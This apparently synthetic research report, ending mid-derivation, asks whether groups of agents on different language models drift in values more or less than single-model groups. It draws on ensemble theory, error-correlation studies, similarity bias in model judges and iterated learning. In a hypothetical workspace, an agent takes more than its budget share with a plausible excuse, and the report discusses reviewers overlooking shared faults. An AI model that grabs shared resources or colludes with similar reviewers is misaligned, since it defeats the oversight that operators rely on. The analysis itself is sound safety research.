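# Does Mixing Different AI Models in a Group Slow or Speed Value Drift?

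## What value drift and model diversity mean, and how to compare groups

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop so that it can read messages, use tools and act over many steps. Developers increasingly have several agents work together, and agents in a group may come to express different values than they do alone. Researchers call this value drift. Most experiments on it use groups made up entirely of copies of one model. In practice, an operator often cannot choose which models the other agents run on, so it matters whether a group of different models drifts more or less than a group of copies.

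Suppose ten agents, running on models from four providers, share a workspace for two weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) observed a similar mix of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The workspace agents read each other's messages, vote on rules and divide a common budget, and nobody resets them during that time. One day an agent starts to take more than its share and posts a plausible reason.

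One prediction is that the other agents will correct the bad conduct. Models with different training have different weaknesses, so an argument that sways one model will probably fail on some of the others, whereas in a group of copies it would sway one after another. The rival prediction is that the bad conduct will spread. Language models pick up on what they read, and a group with four kinds of model has four chances of containing a badly behaved one, whose example then reaches agents that would never have started on their own. Both could happen in the same workspace, to different agents.

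### Measuring drift

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes values as stable principles that guide choices and behaviour, and which agents can pass on or transform when they interact. Researchers can observe only what a language model expresses. For *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) wrote ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour for each of 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard psychology questionnaire. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorses the value, and the average is the agent's score. Other studies count acts, such as thefts in a simulated economy.

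Value drift is the movement of an agent's or group's expressed values or conduct away from a stated reference, usually what the same agents express or do at the start or when alone. The choice of reference can change the result considerably. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared each simulated person's values across a whole series of conversations with that person's values in the first two. By that standard, and under the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9% of personas on GPT-4o and 6.4% on Gemma-4-E4B drifted. The simulated population still ended up with a different spread of values from the one the experimenters had assigned.

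Two simple measures come from Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. They had agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles and placed each agent on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), using a six-item questionnaire. If xᵢ(0) is the starting position of agent i, xᵢ(T) its position after T rounds, and n the number of agents, then

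D = (1/n) · Σ |xᵢ(T) − xᵢ(0)|

is the mean displacement, and S is the share of agents that end on the side of zero where they began.

Take four agents that start at +0.6, +0.4, −0.2 and −0.8 and finish at +0.2, +0.5, +0.1 and −0.5. They have moved by 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so D is 0.275. Only the third agent has changed sides, so S is 0.75. The two measures can easily disagree, since an agent that slides from +0.9 to +0.1 has moved a long way without crossing the middle. Neither measure gives a direction, and the group's average can hide most of the movement: in this example it goes from 0 to only 0.075. (A view on car subsidies is also a rather thin stand-in for a value such as honesty, though the same arithmetic works for both.)

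### Drift and loss of variety

Many studies of agent groups measure how widely the members' views are spread, but a change in spread doesn't show whether their values have drifted for the worse. Four agents with mixed attitudes to honesty might all come to value it highly, so the group would lose variety but improve. If all four instead became less honest by the same amount, the spread would not change.

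Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured the variance of agents' positions separately from their distance from neutral. Groups of 25 agents discussed contested topics such as abortion and immigration, and in each run, all the agents used the same model. Variance fell steeply while the average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, so the agents' positions became more alike but, on average, more extreme. In 53 of 108 runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side. Because the topics have no correct answer, the result cannot show whether the groups' values got better or worse.

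### Why ten personas are not ten models

"Diversity" can refer to at least four kinds of difference between the agents in a group. Agents may differ in architecture, the design of the neural network. They may differ in lineage, the base model and training history from which a model descends; models of one lineage share much of their behaviour. They may come from different providers. Provider is only a rough guide to the other differences, because one company can sell several lineages and several companies can build on the same open model. Or agents may differ only in their prompts, as when a developer tells one copy of a model that it is a nurse and another that it is an accountant.

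In this report, a mixed group has agents that run on two or more different underlying models. A single-model group has the same model behind every agent, whatever roles or personas the agents play. The evidence for classifying groups by model rather than persona is fairly good. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a small social network of agents on five open models and rotated the models among the personas, so each persona ran on different models in different runs. A classifier working from word use alone identified the underlying model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The persona figure is still about 14 times chance, so personas also affect word use. The model also had more effect than the persona on how many comments an agent's posts received. Its share of the variance grew from 10% with two models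 in the network to 32% with four, while the persona's share fell from 9% to 6%. However, all of these networks were mixed, and the study measured attention rather than values.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared mixed groups with single-model groups, though on questions with right answers. They varied personas and models separately, with up to 16 agents voting. The best average accuracy was 65.5% with neither kind of diversity, 66.0% with personas only, 71.5% with three different models and 76.9% with both. On one science benchmark, they also estimated how many distinct lines of reasoning the agents' texts contained. Personas raised this estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but barely changed accuracy, while different models raised it only to 1.25 but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas seem to make agents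 sound different without changing their judgments much, at least when all the agents use the same model.

Adding more personas does not seem to solve this. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models detailed human profiles and found that their responses fell into a few clusters, while human responses spread over the whole range. Sampling more profiles did not remove the clusters.

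Lineage is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained "student" models on strings of numbers from a "teacher" with a planted liking for some animal, to see whether the students picked it up. When student and teacher were the same small Pythia model, the student showed a stronger preference than every comparison student in 97% of runs. The figure was 47% when the two models had the same initial weights but a different order of training data, and 14% when they had different architectures. The transfer evidently still occurs, though more weakly, without the shared starting point that earlier work had suggested it might need.

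Labels such as "heterogeneous" therefore need to be checked against the models used. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) drew their mixed teams only from Anthropic and OpenAI models, so any team of four had at least two members from the same company. That may matter because models from the same company or with the same architecture tend to agree more often when both are wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025).

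### How agents change each other

Agents influence one another through three channels, and the effects last for different lengths of time.

The most direct channel is the text in a model's current context, which it reads as it writes. Liu and colleagues showed an agent five earlier answers, shifted some of them towards one extreme of a value, and measured how far the agent's own answers followed. When the average score of those answers shifted by one point, Qwen3-8B's own score moved by about 0.56 points. Nothing inside the model changes. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) found signs that the pull between agents depends only on the current prompt and does not build up inside them, unlike in classical models of opinion, where each person carries a changed view into the next round. If that holds generally, removing the transcript from an agent's context would also remove its influence.

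Stored memory makes the influence last longer. Many agents write notes to an external store and look them up later. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) explains that the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, and the memory works by putting retrieved text back into the prompt. A bad argument from Monday can return on Friday, perhaps as a one-line summary without the objections that other agents raised. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes the resulting loop for toxic language, in which later agents read each agent's output in transcripts and compressed memories.

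The third channel is training on outputs. It changes the model's weights, so clearing the transcript and memory does not remove the effect. Harmful training data is also hard to catch by reading it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models trained on their own output became less safe even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful, and that an extra round of safety training did not fully restore their safety. Because each model learned from its own output, the finding is only indirect evidence about mixed groups.

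Mixing models of different lineages may protect against value drift more in training than in conversation. Any language model can read a persuasive message, whoever wrote it, but the hidden transfer that Tang and colleagues studied works best between closely related models.

### Better than what?

Whether diversity helps depends on what the mixed group is compared with. In an invented example, single-model groups of ten agents end two weeks with a mean displacement of 0.10 for model 1, 0.20 for model 2, 0.40 for model 3 and 0.70 for model 4, all in a bad direction. A mixed group with three agents each on models 1 and 2 and two each on models 3 and 4 ends at 0.25.

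To judge that figure one needs to know what the same ten agents would show if each behaved exactly as it does among its own kind. This is the mixture baseline, the average of the single-model results weighted by each model's share of the mixed group:

B = Σ wₖRₖ, with wₖ = nₖ/n

Rₖ is the result of the single-model group for model k, and nₖ is the number of agents running model k in the mixed group. In the example, B = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.31.

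| Comparison | Its drift | Mixed group (0.25) | What the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-model group | 0.10 | Worse by 0.15 | Should an operator use only model 1? |
| Worst single-model group | 0.70 | Better by 0.45 | Is mixing safer than ending up with model 4? |
| Mixture baseline | 0.31 | Better by 0.06 | Does contact between different models itself reduce drift? |

The same result counts as harm in the first row and as a benefit in the third. The first row matters to an operator who knows that model 1 is the steadiest. The dispute between correction and contagion depends on the third row, because a mixed group can do better than its worst member simply by containing fewer copies of that member.

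Published conclusions also depend on the comparison used. Pappu and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on human teams between strong synergy, where a team at least matches its best member, and weak synergy, where it beats its members' average. On five benchmarks, their mixed teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the best member. Yang and colleagues found that a mixture of three models beat the average of the single-model runs. The two results are compatible because a team can beat the average and still fall short of its best member. Pappu and colleagues' standard also differs slightly from the first row of the table, since it uses one agent working alone instead of a group of copies, and copies may talk each other into or out of an answer.

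Even a comparison with the mixture baseline can hide opposite effects on different models. Suppose all ten agents in the mixed group end at 0.25. The agents on model 4 have then drifted far less than they do among copies of themselves (0.25 against 0.70), while those on model 1 have drifted two and a half times as much (0.25 against 0.10). Correction and contagion have both occurred, but the group average shows only their net effect. A careful study therefore also reports each model's agents separately.

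The formula works for quantities that average over agents, such as displacement or violations per agent, but not for variance. If every agent on one model sits at +0.5 and every agent on another at −0.5, each single-model group has a variance of zero, while an even mixture has a variance of 0.25 before the agents interact. A fair baseline for variance pools the agents' positions from the single-model runs and computes the variance of the pooled positions.

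### Drift without contact, and its speed

Agents also change when they have no contact with each other. A solo control measures this change by running the same agents alone for the same number of rounds. Fadel and colleagues gave each group and its solo counterpart identical first-round texts, and the solo agents then saw only their own earlier writing. The solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. Without this control, researchers would have attributed the groups' entire loss to discussion. The groups still ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs.

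Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found a similar split in displacement, also in single-model groups. Claude Opus 5 agents with firmly committed personas moved by an average of 0.51 with discussion and 0.26 without it, so about half of the movement occurred even without peers. Every agent kept its side without discussion, but only 60% did with it. GPT-4.1 agents moved slightly less with discussion (0.16) than without it (0.19). This control is a little less clean than the other, because the agents without peers also didn't write a statement, and writing may itself change or harden a view.

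In the invented example, suppose the solo runs, weighted in the same way, average 0.24. Contact then adds 0.07 to drift in the single-model groups and only 0.01 in the mixed one. The gap is still 0.06, but it now looks large because mixing has removed most of the drift that contact causes.

Speed is separate from the end point. Two groups may both finish at a displacement of 0.4, one after three rounds and the other after thirty, but someone who checks on the agents every ten rounds can step in only with the slower group. Fadel and colleagues measure speed by the round in which variance first falls to half its starting value. In their ordinary discussions, variance halved after 2.8 rounds on average. The most effective of the three prompting strategies they tried, which among other things showed each agent the arguments in both orders, delayed this to about 4.0 rounds, counting only the runs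 in which variance did halve. By the tenth round, variance had halved in 91 of the 108 runs with the strategy, compared with 105 without it, so the strategy slowed the loss but mostly did not prevent it. An experiment that compares mixed and single-model groups only at the end could miss a difference like this.

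## When different models correct each other's errors, and how independent they are

The prediction that different models will correct each other comes mainly from ensemble theory, which studies how to combine several predictors into one. Suppose five agents vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The vote fails only if at least three of them are wrong at once, and the chance of that is

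10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The group is therefore wrong on about 5.8% of questions, although each member is wrong on 20%. Adding more independent members brings the group's error rate closer to zero, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. If the five agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, their vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

Under the theorem, independence helps only if the members tend to be right. If each agent picks the wrong option 60% of the time, the majority of five independent agents is wrong 68% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

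Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and perfect copying. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 if two members' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For n members whose errors each have variance σ² and are all equally correlated, the average of their errors has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Extra members shrink only the second term. The shared part, ρσ², stays however large the group gets. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of members, meaning how many independent members would produce an equally steady average:

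n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five members and ρ = 0.6, the effective number of independent members is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Even with a thousand members and the same correlation, it would be less than 1.7.

### What disagreement is worth

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much disagreement helps when predictors give numbers and the group's answer is their average. Let f be the right answer, Vₐ the answer of member a, wₐ that member's weight (the weights sum to one) and V̄ the weighted average of the answers. Then

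(f − V̄)² = Σ wₐ(f − Vₐ)² − Σ wₐ(Vₐ − V̄)²

The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the ambiguity, Krogh and Vedelsby's term for the spread of the answers around their average. This "ambiguity decomposition" is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any group on any question.

Suppose an action deserves a rating of 0.8 for honesty, and four agents rate it 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.09. The group's average rating is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.04. The ambiguity is the difference between 0.09 and 0.04, or 0.05. Four copies that all answer 0.5 would have the same average squared error of 0.09, but their ambiguity would be zero, so the group's squared error would also be 0.09.

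The group can never do worse than its average member, but it can do worse than its best one. Here the first two agents, with errors of 0.01, both beat the group. Averaging thus guarantees weak synergy but not strong synergy. By the same identity, adding bad members for variety does not by itself reduce the group's error, because they raise the average error along with the ambiguity. Agreement is also weak evidence of being right, because four agents that all answer 0.3 have zero ambiguity and a squared error of 0.25.

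### A warning from software

Engineers used this kind of argument long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The system then runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.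 Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs if their failures were independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those.

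About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest one possible explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistake. If so, separate training would not remove the overlap.

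Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. The researchers concluded only that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but by less than the independence calculation predicts. Something similar seems to be true of language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half as much as independence would predict.

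### How often language models fail together

Researchers have measured how strongly errors correlate across many language models. In nearly all of this work, the models answer separately and the questions have right answers, so it is indirect evidence about value drift. It shows how independent the models in a mixed group are before they interact.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same wrong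 answer in 99.9% of such cases on Helm, although neither company had announced any link between the two.

The study also estimated how much different features of the models affect agreement. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. On HuggingFace, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5. A shared company or architecture therefore matters, but two strong models from rival companies may still have more errors in common than two weak ones.

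Part of the overlap probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead any model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

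Models' errors also overlap in forecasting, not just on multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, even though they come from different companies.

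*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) allows a direct comparison of mixed and single-model groups, though only for rough numerical estimates by small models. Errors correlated at 0.91 between answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. At those correlations, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and using thirty different models raises that only to about 1.65.

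Larger and newer models don't look much more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.46, which is a little worrying for groups whose members share their reasoning.

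Even a correct average correlation can understate how often every member of a group is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one set of competition mathematics problems, every model failed on 5.2% of the questions, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 questions, so the exact gap is uncertain. Voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every member gets wrong. For value drift, the counterpart would be a bad argument that persuades every model in the group.

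### How much does a different family help?

A mixed group should have an advantage if models from different families have less correlated errors than models from the same family (one developer's line of related models). They do, but the difference is usually small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared same-family and different-family pairs among 15 open models on true-or-false claims. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The table sets one of their comparisons beside those of Kohli and Chen, and gives the effective number of members in a group of five at each correlation.

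| Study and task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Effective members out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 within, 2.0 across |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.6 within, 1.8 across |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.9 within, 2.0 across |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.0 within, 2.5 across |

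The left-hand column covers related models, such as two sizes of Llama, rather than copies of one model. Copies would presumably correlate more strongly, so replacing a single-model group with a mixed one should help more than these rows suggest. However, spreading the group over several companies seems to add at most half an effective member. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated.

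Gorbett and colleagues also explain why lower correlation may do little to reduce shared mistakes. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they share a mistake on 4.2% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.26, they share one on 3.3%, but this rises to 4.3% if the partner from the other family has an error rate of 15%. In their measurements, pairs from different families shared mistakes on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second kind of probe, the order reversed (8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family). An operator who picks a weaker model for variety may gain nothing.

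Some kinds of variety are more useful, but company names are a poor guide to them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's replies compressed together, which indicates how much structure they share. Pairs with less shared structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest (about −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1), but it held after controlling for the models' ability and for differences in what the replies meant. When groups of five answered by majority vote, those chosen for this kind of variety gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared failures, which fits the earlier finding that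 personas change how agents sound more than how they judge.

Chen likewise found that a mixed ensemble with low correlation beat repeated answers from a single model when the models were matched in quality. But combining models rarely beat using the best one alone, at least on tasks with checkable answers, unless there was a strong signal of which model to use for each question.

### When one model checks another

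Agents in a working group often correct each other through review, where one agent reads another's output and decides whether to object. This works less well when the two agents are similar, because the reviewer may not notice a mistake it would have made itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity to test this. A simple count of agreements would mislead, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

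κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If two models each put 80% probability on the right answer to four-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.64 on the right answer plus 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.013, on the same wrong answer, for a total of about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 means independent errors, and identical models that are fully confident in their answers score 1.

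Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The relationship held after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. This evidence is correlational, and a direct test would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

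*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points to a likely mechanism. When one model's answers serve as the answer key, the models it grades get credit for every mistake they share with it. It therefore overrates weaker models, especially those from its own provider. It also underrates models better than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own are wrong. By analogy, a reviewer with poor values might object to the best-behaved agent in the group, though neither study tested this.

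These results give some support to mixed review, since a model from another lineage is probably less lenient. But this advantage may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers. They found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

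### Do models share values and safety failures?

All of this concerns factual errors, and models with similar knowledge could still have different values. There is less evidence on values, and it is mixed.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had them choose among actions that expressed different values in Schwartz's theory. They then compared how often each model chose each of ten values. These frequencies correlated at 0.99 or above for every pair of models, while the correlations among 47 human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

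This apparent near-total agreement is between profiles averaged over thousands of dilemmas, so two models could choose differently in many individual cases and still favour kindness equally often overall. Each human profile rested on only about 107 answers, so chance alone would make the human profiles vary more. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the human average, so the models may share ordinary priorities rather than a fault. On a standard questionnaire about values, the models varied more, with Gemini averaging 0.70 against the others. In a small sample, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between providers in how much weight their models give to concerns such as loyalty.

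Hiring is a closer test of practical judgment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants independently. Some were no doubt a bad fit for the job, but applicants rejected by one model were evidently much more likely to be rejected by the rest.

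Few studies directly measure how often models of different lineages give harmful answers to the same prompts, which would be the most relevant quantity for safety failures. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) comes fairly close. It fitted a statistical model to 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in five families, giving each harmful prompt one difficulty level shared by all configurations. The statistical model also accounted for each configuration's overall safety and the prompt's language, and it predicted the responses well. Some prompts therefore seem to be hard for all the configurations, though the study doesn't report how strongly failures correlate between lineages.

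Overall rates of unsafe behaviour differ a great deal between models. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and found that 49.5% of the Qwen model's responses were unsafe, compared with 20.7% of GPT-4o's. If the two failed independently, both would give an unsafe response to about 10% of prompts. If GPT-4o failed only where Qwen did, the figure would be 20.7%. Either way, GPT-4o would avoid an unsafe response on most of the prompts where Qwen fails, so in this case the models' difference in safety matters more than the correlation between their failures.

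### Where the theory stops

The jury theorem requires a question with a right answer and members who judge separately. Versions for correlated votes go back at least to Ladha's work, as *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) mentions, but they still require a right answer. Some questions of value come close to having one, such as whether an agent took more than its agreed share of a budget. For many others, such as how to weigh loyalty against fairness, there is no agreed right answer to use as f in the ambiguity formula, so we can measure how far the agents disagree but not how wrong they are.

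Correction can also work without a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Disagreement then serves as an alarm that a single dissenter can set off. If two models again each accept 10% of false claims, the second exposes about 58% of the first one's errors by disagreeing at a correlation of 0.36, and 67% at 0.26. A modest amount of independence may therefore be more useful for an alarm than for a vote. But somebody has to act on the alarm, and the aircraft had a safe fallback, which a group of agents in a shared workspace may not have.

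The larger difficulty is that agents in a workspace read each other's messages before they act. The correlations above describe models that answered alone, and contact can change both the correlation and the average answer. The four agents in the earlier example rated an action at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 when it deserved 0.8. If they talk and all settle on their average of 0.6, the group's squared error stays at 0.04, while the average member's falls from 0.09 to 0.04. That would be correction, since the agents would then act on more accurate views on average. If the agent at 0.3 is the most persuasive and the others adopt its view, every member ends with a squared error of 0.25. The disagreement disappears in both cases, and the formulas cannot predict which will happen because they don't include who influences whom.

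## Whose values spread when learners differ

Predicting whose view the other agents will adopt requires a theory of how views spread. Researchers who study how languages and customs evolve have developed one for people. Its simplest models can be solved by hand, and some of them cover groups whose members differ.

### A chain of identical learners

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous learner's behaviour and then produces the examples the next one learns from. For example, the first person might hear ten sentences of an invented language, work out a rule and speak ten new sentences, which are the only ones the second person hears. This sequence is called a transmission chain. Researchers have run such chains with people learning miniature languages and with songbirds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* entry.

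Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where a chain ends up if its learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h) before the learner has seen anything. After seeing data d, the learner revises this to

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Griffiths and Kalish assume that all the learners have the same prior and that each one "samples", meaning it picks a hypothesis at random according to these revised probabilities. They prove that, far enough down the chain, the starting data stop mattering and a learner holds hypothesis h with probability P(h).

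Suppose each agent in a workspace follows one of two customs, asking before it spends from the common budget or spending freely. Each agent starts with a 70% prior on asking, then watches its predecessor act once. Agents act according to their own custom 80% of the time. By the formula above, an agent adopts free spending 20% of the time if its predecessor's custom is asking, and adopts asking 48% of the time if its predecessor's custom is free spending. The chance that an agent adopts asking settles at 0.475/(0.475 + 0.204), or 70%, where switches in the two directions balance. If the first agent's custom is free spending, the chances that the next four agents adopt asking are 48%, 63%, 68% and 69%.

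The core of the proof is one line. If hypotheses already occur as often as the prior predicts, the data occur with probability P(d), and the next learner holds h with probability

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h)

The prior is therefore the only distribution over hypotheses that stays the same from one learner to the next, as long as learners can get from any hypothesis to any other. Intuitively, the chain converges to the prior because the first examples enter it only once, while the prior affects every learner. Showing each learner more data only slows this convergence.

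People seem to behave somewhat like this. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which chains of people learned how one quantity depends on another. It reports that the chains arrived at a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person saw.

If language models behave similarly, a chain of copies of one model should drift towards that model's leanings. Good advice given only to the first agent would wear off, and so would a bad example. Whether this drift is harmful depends on what the model leans towards.

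### Mixing two kinds of learner

The theorem assumes that every learner has the same prior, which a group of different models would presumably violate. *When extremists win* drops this assumption. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues presented the study as a conference paper in 2017 and published a longer version with an experiment on people in 2018.

In their main example, each learner hears ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then speaks ten of its own. The two types of learner differ in what they expect and how firmly they expect it. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already heard *a* sentences that followed the rule and *b* that broke it. "Strong" learners have a Beta(1,10) prior, so they expect about 9% of sentences to follow the rule, as firmly as if they had already heard 11 sentences. "Weak" learners have a Beta(2,1) prior, so they expect 67%, as firmly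 as if they had heard only three.

Navarro and colleagues simulated 100,000 chains of 20 learners for each kind of group, starting every chain with five sentences that followed the rule and five that didn't. Chains with only strong learners settled at 9% and chains with only weak learners at 67%, as the theorem predicts. In the mixed chains, each learner was equally likely to be either type. These chains settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two priors. That average is also the mixture baseline, because each type's own chain settles at its prior.

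Mixing changed weak learners much more than strong ones. Weak learners followed the rule 67% of the time among their own kind but 36% in mixed chains, while strong learners rose only from 9% to 17.5%. A few sentences from the other type easily outweigh a weak learner's prior, but not a strong learner's.

### Working out the result by hand

The 27% follows from a short calculation. Suppose a learner with a Beta(a, b) prior hears n sentences, of which x follow the rule. On average, the share of its own sentences that follow the rule is (a + x)/(a + b + n). Let s = a + b be the strength of the prior and μ = a/s its mean. The same quantity is then

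λμ + (1 − λ)(x/n), with λ = s/(s + n)

The learner's stubbornness, λ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives its own prior view. With ten sentences, λ is 11/21 (0.52) for strong learners and 3/13 (0.23) for weak ones.

Let w be each type's share of the learners and p the average at which the chain settles. Once the chain has settled, the next learner hears p on average and must also produce p on average:

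p = Σ w[λμ + (1 − λ)p]

The shares add up to one, so the terms in p partly cancel, leaving

p = Σwλμ / Σwλ

This is an average of the types' priors in which each type counts in proportion to its numbers times its stubbornness. For the mixed chain,

p = (0.5 × 0.524 × 0.091 + 0.5 × 0.231 × 0.667) / (0.5 × 0.524 + 0.5 × 0.231) ≈ 0.267

which agrees with the simulation. Putting 0.267 back into the formula for a single learner gives 0.36 for the weak type and 0.175 for the strong type, again as simulated. The strong learners make up half the chain but have 69% of the weight.

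A rearrangement shows when mixing matters. If λ̄ is the average stubbornness, the gap between the mixed chain and the mixture baseline is

p − Σwμ = Cov(λ, μ) / λ̄

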